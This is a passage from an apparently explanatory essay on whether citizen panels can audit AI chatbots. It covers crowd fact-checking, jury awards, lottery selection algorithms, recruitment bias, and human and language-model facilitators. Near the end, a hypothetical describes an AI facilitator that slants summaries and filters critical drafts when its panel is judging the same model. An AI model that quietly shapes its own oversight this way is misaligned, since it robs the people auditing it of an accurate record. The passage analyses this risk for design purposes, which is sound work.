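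The three professionals often disagreed. They all gave the same verdict on 49% of articles and three different verdicts on 9%. The average correlation between their accuracy ratings was 0.62. Allen and colleagues then compared the professionals' average rating with the average ratings of crowds balanced between Democrats and Republicans. Among people who knew the publisher, the correlation was 0.58 for a crowd of 8 and 0.66 for a crowd of 22.

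The second figure is higher than 0.62, but it doesn't show that 22 untrained people beat a fact-checker, because it is the crowd's correlation with the average of three fact-checkers, which is less noisy than any one of them. A fourth fact-checker who correlated at 0.62 with each of the three would correlate at about 0.72 with their average. It is still impressive that people who read a few lines came so close to professionals who did research.

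Allen and colleagues also tested how well the crowd could separate articles that most of the fact-checkers called true from the rest. Given one article of each kind, a crowd of 26 people who knew each article's publisher rated the true one higher 86% of the time. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, this corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5. The figure was 90% or more for articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous and between 74% and 78% for the others, where the fact-checkers' own disagreement limits how well a crowd can match their verdicts.

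The crowd did well even though individual participants often misjudged headlines, and Allen and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that individuals can reliably identify false information. Using only the better-performing half of participants, such as those who knew more about politics, did not significantly improve the performance of a crowd of 26, but it roughly halved the number of people needed to match the agreement between fact-checkers.

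Some of this success may depend on the setting. Facebook chose the articles, and the researchers could not check how. Political balance also helped, because Democrats and Republicans are about equally numerous and their biases can cancel out. Allen and colleagues warn that where one group is much larger, an average could let the majority certify falsehoods about a minority. In a city where most residents own their homes, a crowd that mirrors the population might well overlook what happens to tenants.

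Participants in this experiment also could not choose what to rate, whereas users of X choose which posts to fact-check through Community Notes. *Trust the crowd* cites evidence that crowdsourced fact-checkers more often check claims from people with opposing views. Even if each of their judgements were accurate, together they could give a distorted picture of who spreads falsehoods. Members of the public could give a similarly distorted picture of a chatbot if they sent in only the transcripts that annoyed them.

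Discussion and averaging can also work together. Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* cites a 2018 experiment by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues in which the combined answers from a small number of debates were more accurate than the average of a large crowd. Small groups can share information, while keeping the groups separate stops one persuasive person from misleading everybody. However, the questions had numerical answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower.

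### Agreement on outrage, disagreement on dollars

Moral questions have no answer key, but researchers can still measure whether different people and groups reach the same judgement. Such agreement matters in American civil juries, which sometimes award punitive damages to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim.

Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared outrage and erratic awards*, gave people eligible for jury service a set of personal injury cases. Participants largely agreed on how outrageous each defendant's behaviour was and how severe the punishment should be. Their dollar awards were much more erratic, even when the researchers combined individual answers into simulated juries.

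The scale seems to be a large part of the problem. A rating scale has a top and a bottom, but an award can be any amount, so two jurors who are equally outraged by a case can still disagree about how much money is a severe punishment. One may think of $200,000 and the other of $20 million.

In *Deliberating about Dollars*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) tested how deliberation affected the awards made by more than 500 mock juries. The juries' awards were systematically higher than those their median members had favoured beforehand, which the researchers call a severity shift. They attribute it to a rhetorical asymmetry, in which arguments for a larger award are more persuasive than arguments for a smaller one. Deliberation also made the awards less predictable.

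Discussion had a different effect when juries rated how severe the punishment should be instead of choosing an amount. It raised high ratings and lowered low ones. A panel discussing chatbot replies might likewise come to see serious cases as more serious and trivial ones as more trivial. This would help if its first impressions had ranked the cases correctly, but do harm otherwise.

These experiments support asking lay participants to rate how bad something is on a scale with fixed ends. They give much less support to asking for a fine or any other unbounded number. Two panels might agree completely that it is wrong to hide the existence of a free tribunal from tenants but still propose penalties that differ a hundredfold.

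### The same moral question in a thousand small groups

Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, analysed 3,288 audience members in 1,096 groups of three at a public event in Buenos Aires. Participants heard four short stories, privately rated the behaviour in each from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable), and reported their confidence. In one story, researchers follow their usual procedure and delete an AI program that has said it is afraid and asked them not to. The groups then discussed each story for up to two minutes and wrote down a shared rating if they could agree on one. Finally, participants rated the stories again in private.

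Nearly three-quarters of the debates ended in agreement. Groups agreed more often when their members' initial ratings were closer together. They also agreed more often when the member with the middle rating was confident and the member who found the behaviour least acceptable was not. The member with the middle rating had the most influence on the shared rating. In a group that starts at 0, 9 and 10, the middle rating is 9, so the group may settle well above its average of 6.3. Average ratings moved towards an extreme in 41% of debates and away from one in 43%, though the moves away were larger.

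All the groups heard the same stories in the same room, so they are also small parallel panels. The published figures can be used to compare the groups' shared ratings with the expected result of simple averaging. If three people are picked at random and their ratings averaged, the standard deviation of those averages should be smaller than that of individual ratings by a factor of √3.

| Story | Standard deviation of individual ratings | Expected for averages of three | Standard deviation of groups' shared ratings | Middle half of groups' ratings |
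|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a sexual taboo in private | 3.1 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 0 to 5 |
| Killing a baby to save a family from soldiers | 3.7 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2 to 6 |
| Abortion at 20 weeks | 3.9 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 1 to 8 |
| Deleting the AI program | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 5 to 10 |

The groups' answers varied considerably more than averages of three individual answers would. On abortion, a quarter of the groups that agreed settled on 1 or lower and another quarter on 8 or higher. Their members may well have felt their consensus was reasonable, while a group a few rows away reached the opposite one.

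Part of this spread comes from which groups agreed. Three people who all start near 10 will easily agree on a high number, whereas a group split between 0 and 10 may record no number and be left out of the figures. The middle person's influence probably adds to the spread, since the result then depends on who is in the middle.

Results from large collections of groups were more consistent. Navajas and colleagues gave the story about the AI program to another 194 groups at a conference in Vancouver. The average shared rating was 8.1, compared with 7.2 in Buenos Aires, and the median was 8 in both places. The two audiences had different mixes of people, so the difference in averages may not come from the method. A single group of three is a poor guide to what a community thinks, but the median across many such groups may be fairly stable.

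### Parallel citizens' juries

Having two citizens' juries answer the same question separately would be a better test than two-minute conversations. There is little evidence of this kind, because a public authority normally commissions one jury for one decision. There seems to be no published count of how often separate juries with the same question, briefing and timetable reached the same conclusion.

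Even two perfectly run juries would sometimes disagree, because each is a small sample. Suppose each jury has 35 members, about the average size, and decides by simple majority. Suppose also that 60% of the community would support a proposal after deliberating. If members vote independently, each jury has about an 89% chance of supporting it, and the two juries will agree about 80% of the time. If the community would split 55 to 45, they will agree only about 60% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected from coin flips. If it would split 75 to 25, they will almost always agree.

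Discussion could make a jury's verdict more or less reliable. The small groups in Buenos Aires differed more than sampling alone would explain, and juries might too if their most confident members happen to lean one way. But a jury has more members, several days and a balanced briefing, so chance influences early in the discussion have more opportunity to even out.

Agreement between juries is also harder to score than agreement between ratings, because juries usually write recommendations. One jury might say that a housing chatbot must always mention the tribunal, and another that it must do so only when a tenant disputes a deduction of more than €200. A company would have to build a different product to satisfy each jury, but both juries would have rejected the current chatbot. Before the juries met, the organisers would need to decide whether agreement means the same verdict on the chatbot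 or the same recommendation.

The size of the majority also matters. If two juries reach opposite verdicts by 18 votes to 17, the cause is more likely to be a divided city than a faulty procedure. Readers can judge this only if the organisers publish the vote counts.

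## How recruitment changes what a panel concludes

Two juries can also reach opposite verdicts because different kinds of people sat on them. Suppose that, after hearing all the evidence, 70% of a city's tenants and 40% of its other residents would say the housing chatbot must always mention the tribunal. If a third of residents rent, a jury that mirrors the city is equally likely to go either way. If the organisers recruit through tenants' groups and 80% of jurors rent, expected support rises from 50% to 64%, and a jury of 35 will back the rule more than nine times in ten.

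### Four ways to fill the seats

An open call, in which organisers advertise and interested people come forward, is the cheapest recruitment method. The sample is self-selected because it depends on people's own decisions about taking part. Those who volunteer tend to have free evenings and strong views, so the panel will probably lack both tenants with two jobs and tenants who got their whole deposit back and never thought about it again.

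Research on AI more often uses paid online pools, lists of people who have signed up to do surveys and small tasks for money. These pools miss people who are rarely online or don't find the pay worthwhile. Researchers can set targets for age or politics, but they can fill them only from the people on the list. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tried to select from 1,394 online raters of language models a panel that matched US adults on seven traits. The largest they could manage had 145 members, only 56 of them based in the United States.

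A stratified lottery invites people at random, so nobody needs to have heard of the panel or joined a list. It mainly misses people who decline.

Organisers can also recruit specifically from an affected community. If 3% of a city's residents have ever disputed a rental deposit, a random panel of 40 will contain about one of them on average, and about 30% of the time it will contain none. A panel recruited through advice centres could consist entirely of such people, who may know what a useful reply looks like. It would still miss tenants who never sought advice, perhaps because they didn't know they could, and it wouldn't represent landlords. That trade-off seems reasonable for noticing what a chatbot leaves out, but less so for deciding what the whole city should require of it.

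### Selection by lottery

A typical lottery has four steps:

1. Organisers send invitations to thousands of randomly chosen residents.
2. Those who accept form a pool of volunteers. Average response rates are usually between 2 and 5%, according to Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*. Older and more educated people are more likely to accept, as Flanigan and Volić (2026) note in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*.
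3. Organisers set quotas that roughly match the population. A panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women, for example.
4. A program randomly draws a panel that meets every quota.

The quotas correct the pool's imbalances, but they make it impossible to give every volunteer the same chance of selection. Suppose that half of a city's residents are graduates, and that 100 people, 80 of them graduates, volunteer for a panel of 10. Without quotas, everyone would have a 10% chance. The quotas require five graduates and five non-graduates, so the average chance for a graduate is only 6.25%.

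The quotas don't determine how seats are divided within each group. A panel of five graduate tenants and five non-graduate owners would meet every quota, even though the pool's 60 graduate owners would get no seats. The table shows each volunteer's chance of being selected under two lotteries.

| Volunteers | Number in the pool | Chance when the lowest chance is as high as possible | Chance when every valid panel is equally likely |
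|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate owners | 60 | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Graduate tenants | 20 | 6.3% | 13.3% |
| Non-graduate owners | 15 | 8.3% | 17.8% |
| Non-graduate tenants | 5 | 75% | 46.6% |

The first lottery follows the principle behind Leximin, the algorithm Flanigan and colleagues introduced. It makes the lowest chance of selection as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Listing every valid panel would take too long, since even this small example has almost 19 billion. The program starts with a few valid panels and works out the fairest lottery among them. It searches for another panel that would make the lottery fairer, adds it and repeats the calculation. When no further panel would help, it draws a panel from the final lottery.

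Earlier software picked members one at a time, checking only that it could still meet the quotas. Flanigan and colleagues tested a widely used program of this kind on the volunteer pools of ten real panels, and in nine of them it gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection. In one pool, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 seats, an average chance of 6.4%. The lowest chance for any volunteer was at most 0.03% under the old program and 2.6% under Leximin.

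The people with tiny chances of selection usually had several over-represented traits at once. Such people are also more likely to volunteer, but not by enough to offset the lowest chances. In the typical pool, the unluckiest volunteer's chance was less than a hundredth of the average. To make up for that, people like them would have to accept invitations 100 times as often as the average person, which is impossible when the average acceptance rate is 2 to 5%.

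Unequal chances of selection also give people a reason to lie. In the example, a graduate owner who claimed to be a non-graduate tenant would raise their chance under the first lottery from about 6% to well over half. Flanigan and Volić cite game-theoretic work showing that organisers need to limit such inequalities to prevent manipulation. They also report that organisers used Panelot, a free website offering these algorithms, to draw 1,071 assemblies in 2024 and 2025.

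### Newer lotteries and replacements for dropouts

Leximin controls each person's chance of selection, but not who is selected together. Its final lottery may contain only a few panels, so some pairs of volunteers may always serve together and others never. *Maximally Random Sortition* (De Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) instead makes every panel that meets the quotas equally likely, as in the last column of the table. This is equivalent to drawing 10 names from a hat and redrawing all 10 until they meet the quotas, but the paper's program is much faster. It worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems.

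They also tested what happens to traits the quotas don't cover, by removing one category of quotas, such as age, and checking how often the panels still met them. Panels chosen by their method met the removed quotas more often than panels chosen by the Leximin family of methods, which for a fair share of traits never met them. This is an advantage for an audit, because organisers won't think of every trait that matters. The drawback is that individuals have less equal chances of being selected, although a second version of the method can keep Leximin's chances and randomise everything else.

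A balanced panel can also become unbalanced if members drop out before it meets. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, examined who dropped out of 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, members of racial minorities, people with less permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out at higher rates. Assos and colleagues suggest that people with fewer resources may be less able to attend when childcare falls through or work comes up at the last minute. A panel on housing would therefore tend to lose the tenants it most needs to hear from.

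Organisers usually keep alternates ready, but they must choose them before they know who will leave. Assos and colleagues use data from past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out. They simulate many possible sets of dropouts and choose the alternates who would, on average, best restore the quotas. On data from real assemblies, this kept panels closer to their quotas than the usual rules of thumb did, with fewer alternates.

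### Whether a few dozen people can represent a city

*Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* describes citizens' assemblies as "a microcosm of wider society". Critics reply that a few dozen people are too few for that. If 40 people are drawn purely at random and asked a question that divides the public evenly, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 15 percentage points. A group that makes up 5% of the population has a 13% chance of having no members on the panel. Quotas remove this luck only for the traits they cover.

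Self-selection is a more serious problem, because a larger panel doesn't fix it. The Finnish mini-public on immigration provides unusually good evidence of this. Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2013), in *Deliberation within and across Enclaves*, measured everyone's attitudes beforehand on a scale from 0 (against immigration) to 14 (in favour). They invited 183 sceptics who had volunteered, but only 86 came. Those 86 averaged 4.7, while the published figures imply that the absentees averaged about 4.0. A quota for sceptics would not have revealed that those who came were, on average, milder than those who stayed at home.

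Defenders of small panels can answer that a panel needs enough variety for its members to hear the main objections to their views, not enough to estimate a percentage. The lottery also stops whoever commissions the panel from picking allies. This justifies using a small panel to explain why a chatbot should mention a free tribunal, but it does little to justify a press release saying that 62% of the city considers the chatbot unfair. Organisers who want such a figure need hundreds of participants, as in a deliberative poll, and must also check whether the people who came held different views from those who didn't.

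### Like-minded and mixed groups

Recruitment also determines whom panel members talk to. In the review of 80 studies described earlier, polarisation rose in most studies of like-minded groups. The Finnish experiment tested this by randomly assigning sceptics and supporters of immigration to groups that either shared their view or were evenly split. Every discussion group had a moderator and the same rules. A control group only filled in the surveys.

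| Participants | Before | After | Change | Change in the control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics among sceptics | 5.05 | 5.73 | +0.67 | +0.50 |
| Sceptics in mixed groups | 4.33 | 6.12 | +1.80 | +0.50 |
| Supporters among supporters | 10.44 | 10.73 | +0.29 | −0.51 |
| Supporters in mixed groups | 9.95 | 9.90 | −0.06 | −0.51 |

Grönlund and colleagues concluded that deliberative rules curb polarisation, since even sceptics who talked only to each other became more favourable to immigration. The control group makes this less convincing, because sceptics who discussed nothing moved almost as far, probably in part because people chosen for low scores tend to score closer to the middle the second time. Supporters in the control group became less favourable, while supporters who talked to each other became slightly more favourable. Compared with the control group, discussion seems to have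 made supporters more favourable by about 0.8 points.

The clearest effect was on sceptics in mixed groups, who moved 1.3 points further than the controls. By chance, they had started lower than the other sceptics, so they had more room to rise. Supporters in mixed groups barely moved. Mixing tenants with landlords might therefore change only one side's mind, so organisers can't assume it will produce a compromise.

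Another Finnish experiment, *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019), varied the discussion rules instead of the mix of participants. People discussed a linguistic minority with others who shared their attitude towards it. Groups that talked freely became more extreme, but groups with deliberative norms did not. *Deliberative Distortions*, a study of small-group discussions, found only faint tendencies for members' views to become more alike and more moderate. So a like-minded panel does not necessarily polarise, at least if it follows deliberative norms.

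People may also behave differently in a group without being persuaded of anything. *Deliberation in Group Decisions* (Jachimowicz and Puppe, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 216 people, mostly students, each divided 10 points, worth €0.50 apiece, between themselves and a local refugee organisation. They first decided alone. They then joined groups of three, discussed the decision in an anonymous chat for up to 15 minutes, and voted on how much to keep. Finally, they decided alone again.

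Participants who started out selfish kept 9.0 points on average when alone. In groups with only other selfish people, they voted to keep 7.2. In mixed groups, selfish participants went from keeping 8.8 points to 6.5, while generous participants kept slightly more than before, going from 3.2 to 3.9. When they decided alone again, the selfish participants went back to keeping about 8.5 points, and the generous participants from mixed groups went back to 3.3.

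This return suggests that people followed a norm of fairness while others were involved and then dropped it. A panel judging a chatbot might likewise agree on a strict verdict that its members would not give in private an hour later, so it is worth recording both the group verdict and the private ones. The experiment is weakened as evidence because Jachimowicz and Puppe moved the line between selfish and generous from five points to six after seeing the first choices, and because giving up a few euros is quite different from judging a company's product.

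### Who rates the model

Recruitment also affects judgements of language models. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a paid online pool. Each person read five replies to prompts about gender and rated each reply on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings. The replies came from a model without safety filters, which made many of them likely to be objectionable.

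Men rated the replies as 18% less toxic and 21% less stereotyped than women did. Conservatives rated them as 28% more sensitive than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 58% more sensitive than White participants did. People aged 51 to 60 rated them as 41% less helpful than people aged 18 to 30 did. These figures come from a model of ordered ratings, so they probably describe differences in odds rather than in the ratings themselves. Even so, a panel with too many men would probably rate a chatbot as less toxic.

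But members of the same group disagreed a great deal. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 in the other groups they compared. Women don't share a single view that three women on a panel could represent. A quota makes a panel less likely to miss a common reaction, but the panel still needs several people from each group.

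Sana and colleagues applied lottery quotas to the ratings that developers use to train models. They trained one version of their model only on ratings from the 145-member panel described above, and another on ratings from all 1,394 raters, weighting each rater by their chance of being drawn for the panel. This weighting gives, on average, the same training objective as drawing many panels, and it uses every rating.

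The researchers then had OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 judge the resulting models' answers against 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on. The panel-trained model won 62% of the time against one trained in the ordinary way on all the ratings. The weighted version won 52% of the time, barely above chance.

It isn't clear how much of this was due to better representation. Sana and colleagues drew only one panel for the main comparison, so luck may have played a part. Both of their methods also gave raters with the same weight equal influence, however many comparisons they supplied, while ordinary training gave more influence to those who supplied more. That change could have helped even without quotas, which Sana and colleagues call "imperfect proxies for values".

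Survey data suggest which people are likely to find a model's values familiar. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models and compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. They scored the match on each question as

$$\text{match} = 1 - \frac{|\text{person's answer} - \text{model's answer}|}{\text{number of possible answers}}$$

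If a person chooses 2 on a five-point scale and the model chooses 4, the match is 0.6. The average match on questions that every model answered ranged from 0.58 to 0.75, depending on the model.

The models matched richer, more educated and more politically interested people better, but the differences were fairly small. People who felt most comfortable on their income scored about 0.04 higher than those who found it hardest to manage, and Muslims scored 0.035 below the average. The largest country gap was 0.09, between Sweden and Bulgaria.

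Educated people are also the most likely to accept an invitation to a panel. If people are slower to notice a slant that matches their own views, a panel of volunteers would miss more of a model's slants than the public would. Wightman and colleagues didn't test this. They also asked the models for opinions in English, and the answers may reveal little about how the models advise a tenant in Sofia. But this possibility is another reason to set quotas for education.

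Demographic quotas can't make up for recruiting in the wrong place. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted every country to have the same mix of ages, incomes, religions and other traits, the gaps between countries barely shrank. A panel can therefore match the US population on seven traits and still not think like it if most of its members live elsewhere, as 89 of 145 did in Sana and colleagues' panel.

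## Experiments on facilitation and framing

A panel can be representative of its city and still reach a conclusion that depends more on its organisers than on its members. The organisers decide who speaks next and when to move on, and they write the question and the briefing. Researchers have randomly varied several of these choices to see how much they change what groups decide.

### Facilitators with opinions of their own

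When the island state of São Tomé and Príncipe held meetings about its economic priorities, the organisers randomly chose discussion leaders from civil society leaders and public officials, and randomly assigned some of them to more than one meeting. This allowed Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006) to check whether meetings with the same leader reached more similar answers than meetings with different leaders. According to Spada and Vreeland's *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (2013), differences between leaders accounted for over a third of the variation in outcomes, and opinions moved towards the leaders' own preferences.

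Some of that third may be due to chance, because a leader who ran only two or three meetings could get similar answers without influencing anyone. The researchers also recorded the leaders' preferences a week after the meetings, so the groups may have influenced the leaders. Spada and Vreeland think this is unlikely, since the leaders would have to be very influential and very easily swayed.

In their own experiment, Spada and Vreeland also controlled which opinions the moderators expressed. The 107 students in a Yale politics course were asked to decide their writing and exam requirements by a vote that would bind the whole class. They did not know they were in an experiment. They met in 24 groups of four to six, discussed each decision for 15 minutes, and then voted by secret ballot. Some of the moderators, who were graduate students, stayed neutral, while others read out three short scripted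 arguments for one option, at the start, halfway through and just before the vote. Apart from that, they could only nod or shake their heads.

With neutral moderators, 17% of students voted for the less popular writing option, a long paper. Moderators who argued for the long paper raised its support by 20.5 percentage points. In the exam discussion, moderators who argued against the popular option lowered its support by about 20 points, from 94%. Arguing for the more popular option had smaller effects, partly because it had little support left to gain.

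These effects are large for three short statements, but the experiment can't show whether the students followed the moderator's authority or found the arguments convincing. The results are also less certain than the published significance levels suggest. Spada and Vreeland treated the 107 students as independent, although students who had just talked to each other probably influenced one another's votes.

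The experiment also tested a rule that most people would consider fair. In some groups, no one could speak twice until everyone had had a chance to speak. In the writing discussion, this rule raised support for the less popular option by 17 points, regardless of what the moderator said. It made no significant difference in the exam discussion. Even a neutral procedure may therefore change the result of a discussion.

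### The Tanzanian experiment

*Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020) found no sign that facilitators swayed participants. Tanzania had discovered natural gas worth roughly fifteen times its annual GDP, and the researchers surveyed 2,001 adults about what to do with it. They showed 702 of them a half-hour video with arguments for and against various policies. They invited 401 of those viewers to a two-day deliberative poll in Dar es Salaam, and 370 came. Weeks later, interviewers phoned everyone they could reach and asked about the policies again.

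The table shows how far each group differed from the control group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Video only | Video and invitation to the event |
|---|---|---|
| Support for exporting gas | −0.02 | +0.27 |
| Support for cash payments to households | −0.01 | −0.29 |
| Support for saving the revenue | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| Knowledge about the gas | +0.13 | +0.33 |

People who watched the video learned something but barely changed their opinions. Sandefur and colleagues attribute the changes in opinion at the event to deliberation itself. But participants there could also question experts, and they spent two days away from home thinking about gas policy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of talking to other citizens.

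The organisers randomly assigned participants and facilitators to 25 groups of about 15 people, and told the facilitators not to express opinions. If a facilitator was one standard deviation more favourable to a policy, participants ended up only 0.02 standard deviations more favourable. Given the margin of error, an effect above about 0.07 is unlikely, so this is fairly good evidence that these facilitators had little influence. The researchers also found no evidence that participants moved towards their group's initial average, but that estimate is much less precise, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

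Facilitators can also distort the record of a discussion. To check for this, Sandefur and colleagues compared the facilitators' opinions with summaries written by the facilitators and by independent note-takers. They report no relationship, but one of their two estimates is significantly negative, meaning that the summaries leaned away from the facilitator's view. The reason isn't clear, but the facilitators don't seem to have biased the record towards their own opinions.

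### Why the three experiments differ

The obvious difference is that some moderators at Yale argued for an option, while the organisers in Tanzania told facilitators to keep their opinions to themselves. The Yale result therefore shows the effect of a stated opinion, and the Tanzanian result shows how much an unstated one influences participants. An experiment by Farrar and colleagues, which Spada and Vreeland cite, supports this explanation because it found no robust difference between active and passive moderators when neither kind expressed an opinion.

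How researchers measured opinions may also matter. In São Tomé they looked at whole groups' answers, which could reflect what people were willing to say in front of an official, whereas in Tanzania they asked individuals in private. The Yale students were persuaded even though they also voted in secret. But they voted immediately after the moderator's closing argument, while the Tanzanians had weeks for a facilitator's influence to fade. The Tanzanians had also heard from competing experts, which probably made any one person's view less important.

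No experiment varied all these features separately, so how much each contributed is unknown. The most reasonable conclusion is that trained facilitators who keep quiet about their views can run a discussion without deciding its result. But relying on this would be risky when the facilitators work for an organisation with a stake in the result.

Facilitators may also favour a type of outcome without favouring a side. Spada and Vreeland suggest that professional moderators, who often have training in conflict resolution, may prefer consensus. This could help explain why deliberative polls tend not to polarise people while unmoderated laboratory discussions often do.

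### Software instead of a moderator

If human moderators are hard to keep neutral, organisers might use software instead. The Citizens' Parliament, a Finnish deliberative poll on drug policy and fuel prices, tested this with 671 people from a random sample of 30,000. The researchers randomly assigned them to meet in person with a human moderator, online with a human moderator, or online with an automated moderator. Everyone received the same briefing and could question experts.

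Herne and Grönlund's *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?* reports that people learned and changed their opinions in all three conditions. Their opinions moved in the same direction and became less polarised, with slight differences in how much people changed. Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues had predicted in *Good deliberation regardless of mode?* that the type of discussion would make no difference. Lovio's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament* reports that participants became more favourable to legalising cannabis and less favourable to cutting fuel taxes. Herne told Lovio that automated moderation is also considerably cheaper.

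This is encouraging for anyone who wants to run a large panel on a small budget. But these accounts give no effect sizes, so it's hard to tell how large a difference the experiment could have missed. The agreement between the conditions also doesn't show that the discussions were neutral, because if the shared briefing had favoured more liberal drug laws, all three groups would probably have moved in that direction.

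### Language models as facilitators

A language model can take a more active part by asking questions and summarising what people have said. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested a model in this role on a problem that resembles reading transcripts. Groups of five chose one of three invented cities to host a sporting event. Each member saw only some of the facts, and those facts made the city of Myloria look best. Counting one point for each good fact and minus one for each bad fact, the full set gave Myloria 2 points and another city, Eldoron, 6. Members could discover this only by pooling what they knew.

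The experiment randomly assigned 281 groups to have no facilitator, an opening message encouraging people to share information, a human facilitator without special training, or OpenAI's language model GPT-4o as facilitator. The model wrote to the group every 90 seconds. It got people to share more information, mainly because the least active members contributed more. But neither the model nor the human facilitator significantly improved the final decision. With about 70 groups per condition, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of ten percentage points.

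A panel that divides hundreds of chatbot transcripts among its members faces a similar problem. It probably needs someone to count how often the replies mention the tribunal, as well as a facilitator who gets everyone to talk.

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied a task with no right answer. Groups of three discussed for five minutes how to divide money among three charities, then each member privately proposed a division. In the main experiment, 675 people did this once without a facilitator, once with a language model that summarised the discussion, and once with a model that stepped in to deal with problems such as agreeing too quickly. Real donations depended on their answers, and groups that agreed more had more influence.

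The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they changed where some of the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less of the money with the model that dealt with problems than it did without a facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising model. Nobody had designed the models to favour or oppose any charity. Parisi and colleagues examined the transcripts and suggest that the models tended to repeat the divisions of the money that people had proposed, which made even unusual proposals seem more serious.

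The effect on the charities is less certain than the result on agreement, because the researchers had not planned to look for it. Group members also ended up agreeing closely, so the analysis may have overstated the evidence if it counted each person's answer separately. The study had no human facilitator for comparison, and a person who summarised discussions might have had the same effect.

Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. Yet the balance of speaking turns hardly changed, and people sent slightly fewer messages. In a smaller experiment with different instructions, two of the three models wrote more than four-fifths of the words in the discussion, and participants liked those two better than the third, which wrote less. Some people may have felt included because the model acknowledged what they said, which counting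 speaking turns would not show. But a panel's satisfaction with its facilitator is poor evidence that the facilitator was neutral.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, has a narrower job. It writes statements that a divided group might agree on. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

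1. Each member writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model uses each person's written opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The program combines the predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election, and shows the group the winner or several of the leading drafts.
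5. Members criticise the winning statement. The system writes new drafts that take account of the criticisms and repeats the process, and members vote on the results.

The experiments involved 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The preference for the machine's statements was real but modest, since 50% would mean no preference. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on the machine's speed and its potential to serve much larger groups.

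The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their size. After the round of criticism, the statements gave the minority more than proportional weight. Some people would see this as an unfair bias and others as a useful protection, and the rule for combining preferences can make it more or less likely.

For example, suppose three tenants and a landlord are rating two statements about the housing chatbot. The tenants would give 9 out of 10 to the statement that it must always mention the tribunal, and the landlord would give it 2. All four would give 6 to the statement that it should mention the tribunal when someone asks what else they can do. The first statement wins if the rule is to maximise average support (7.25 to 6), but the second wins if the rule is to maximise the support of the least satisfied person (6 to 2). Someone has to choose the rule,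 and no rule is neutral.

Critics also object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that pursuing it may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not think discussion should aim for it. This seems especially relevant to an audit, because if half of a panel thinks a chatbot is treating tenants unfairly and half does not, a statement everyone can accept may leave out the most important finding.

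### A slanted AI on a panel about AI

Suppose the city uses an AI facilitator for its panel on the housing chatbot, and both run on the same model. If that model tends to omit the tribunal, the facilitator's summaries may omit it too. A tenant might say, "Nobody told me I could go to the tribunal," and the summary might record that some members wanted more information about their options. That summary would be accurate and courteous, but it would leave out the tribunal, as the chatbot tends to.

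A system like the Habermas Machine could have a similar effect when it chooses which statements to show. If the second model wrongly predicted that members would dislike harsh criticism of the chatbot, the panel might never see a harshly critical draft. Members could still raise the criticism themselves in the next round, but only if they noticed that it was missing.

Even a small influence could matter. If a community's support for a critical verdict fell from 50% to 44.5%, matching the largest shift that Parisi and colleagues found (5.5 percentage points), the chance that a jury of 35 would back the verdict would fall from 50% to about 26%. Votes may not shift as easily as donations, but a deliberately slanted model might have more influence than one that was not.

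Human facilitators have biases too, but ten facilitators are unlikely to share all of them. One AI facilitating ten tables could push every table in the same direction. A second panel with the same AI might then repeat the error, and the organisers would mistake the agreement for reliability. Spada and Vreeland recommend assigning moderators at random so that their biases may cancel out. Organisers could likewise assign a human facilitator or another company's model to some tables at random, then compare the verdicts.

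Using an AI facilitator may also affect who attends. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* notes that some groups are much less willing to accept AI mediation. A panel on AI would lose something important if people who distrust AI stayed away because an AI was running it.

### Whether discussion weakens framing

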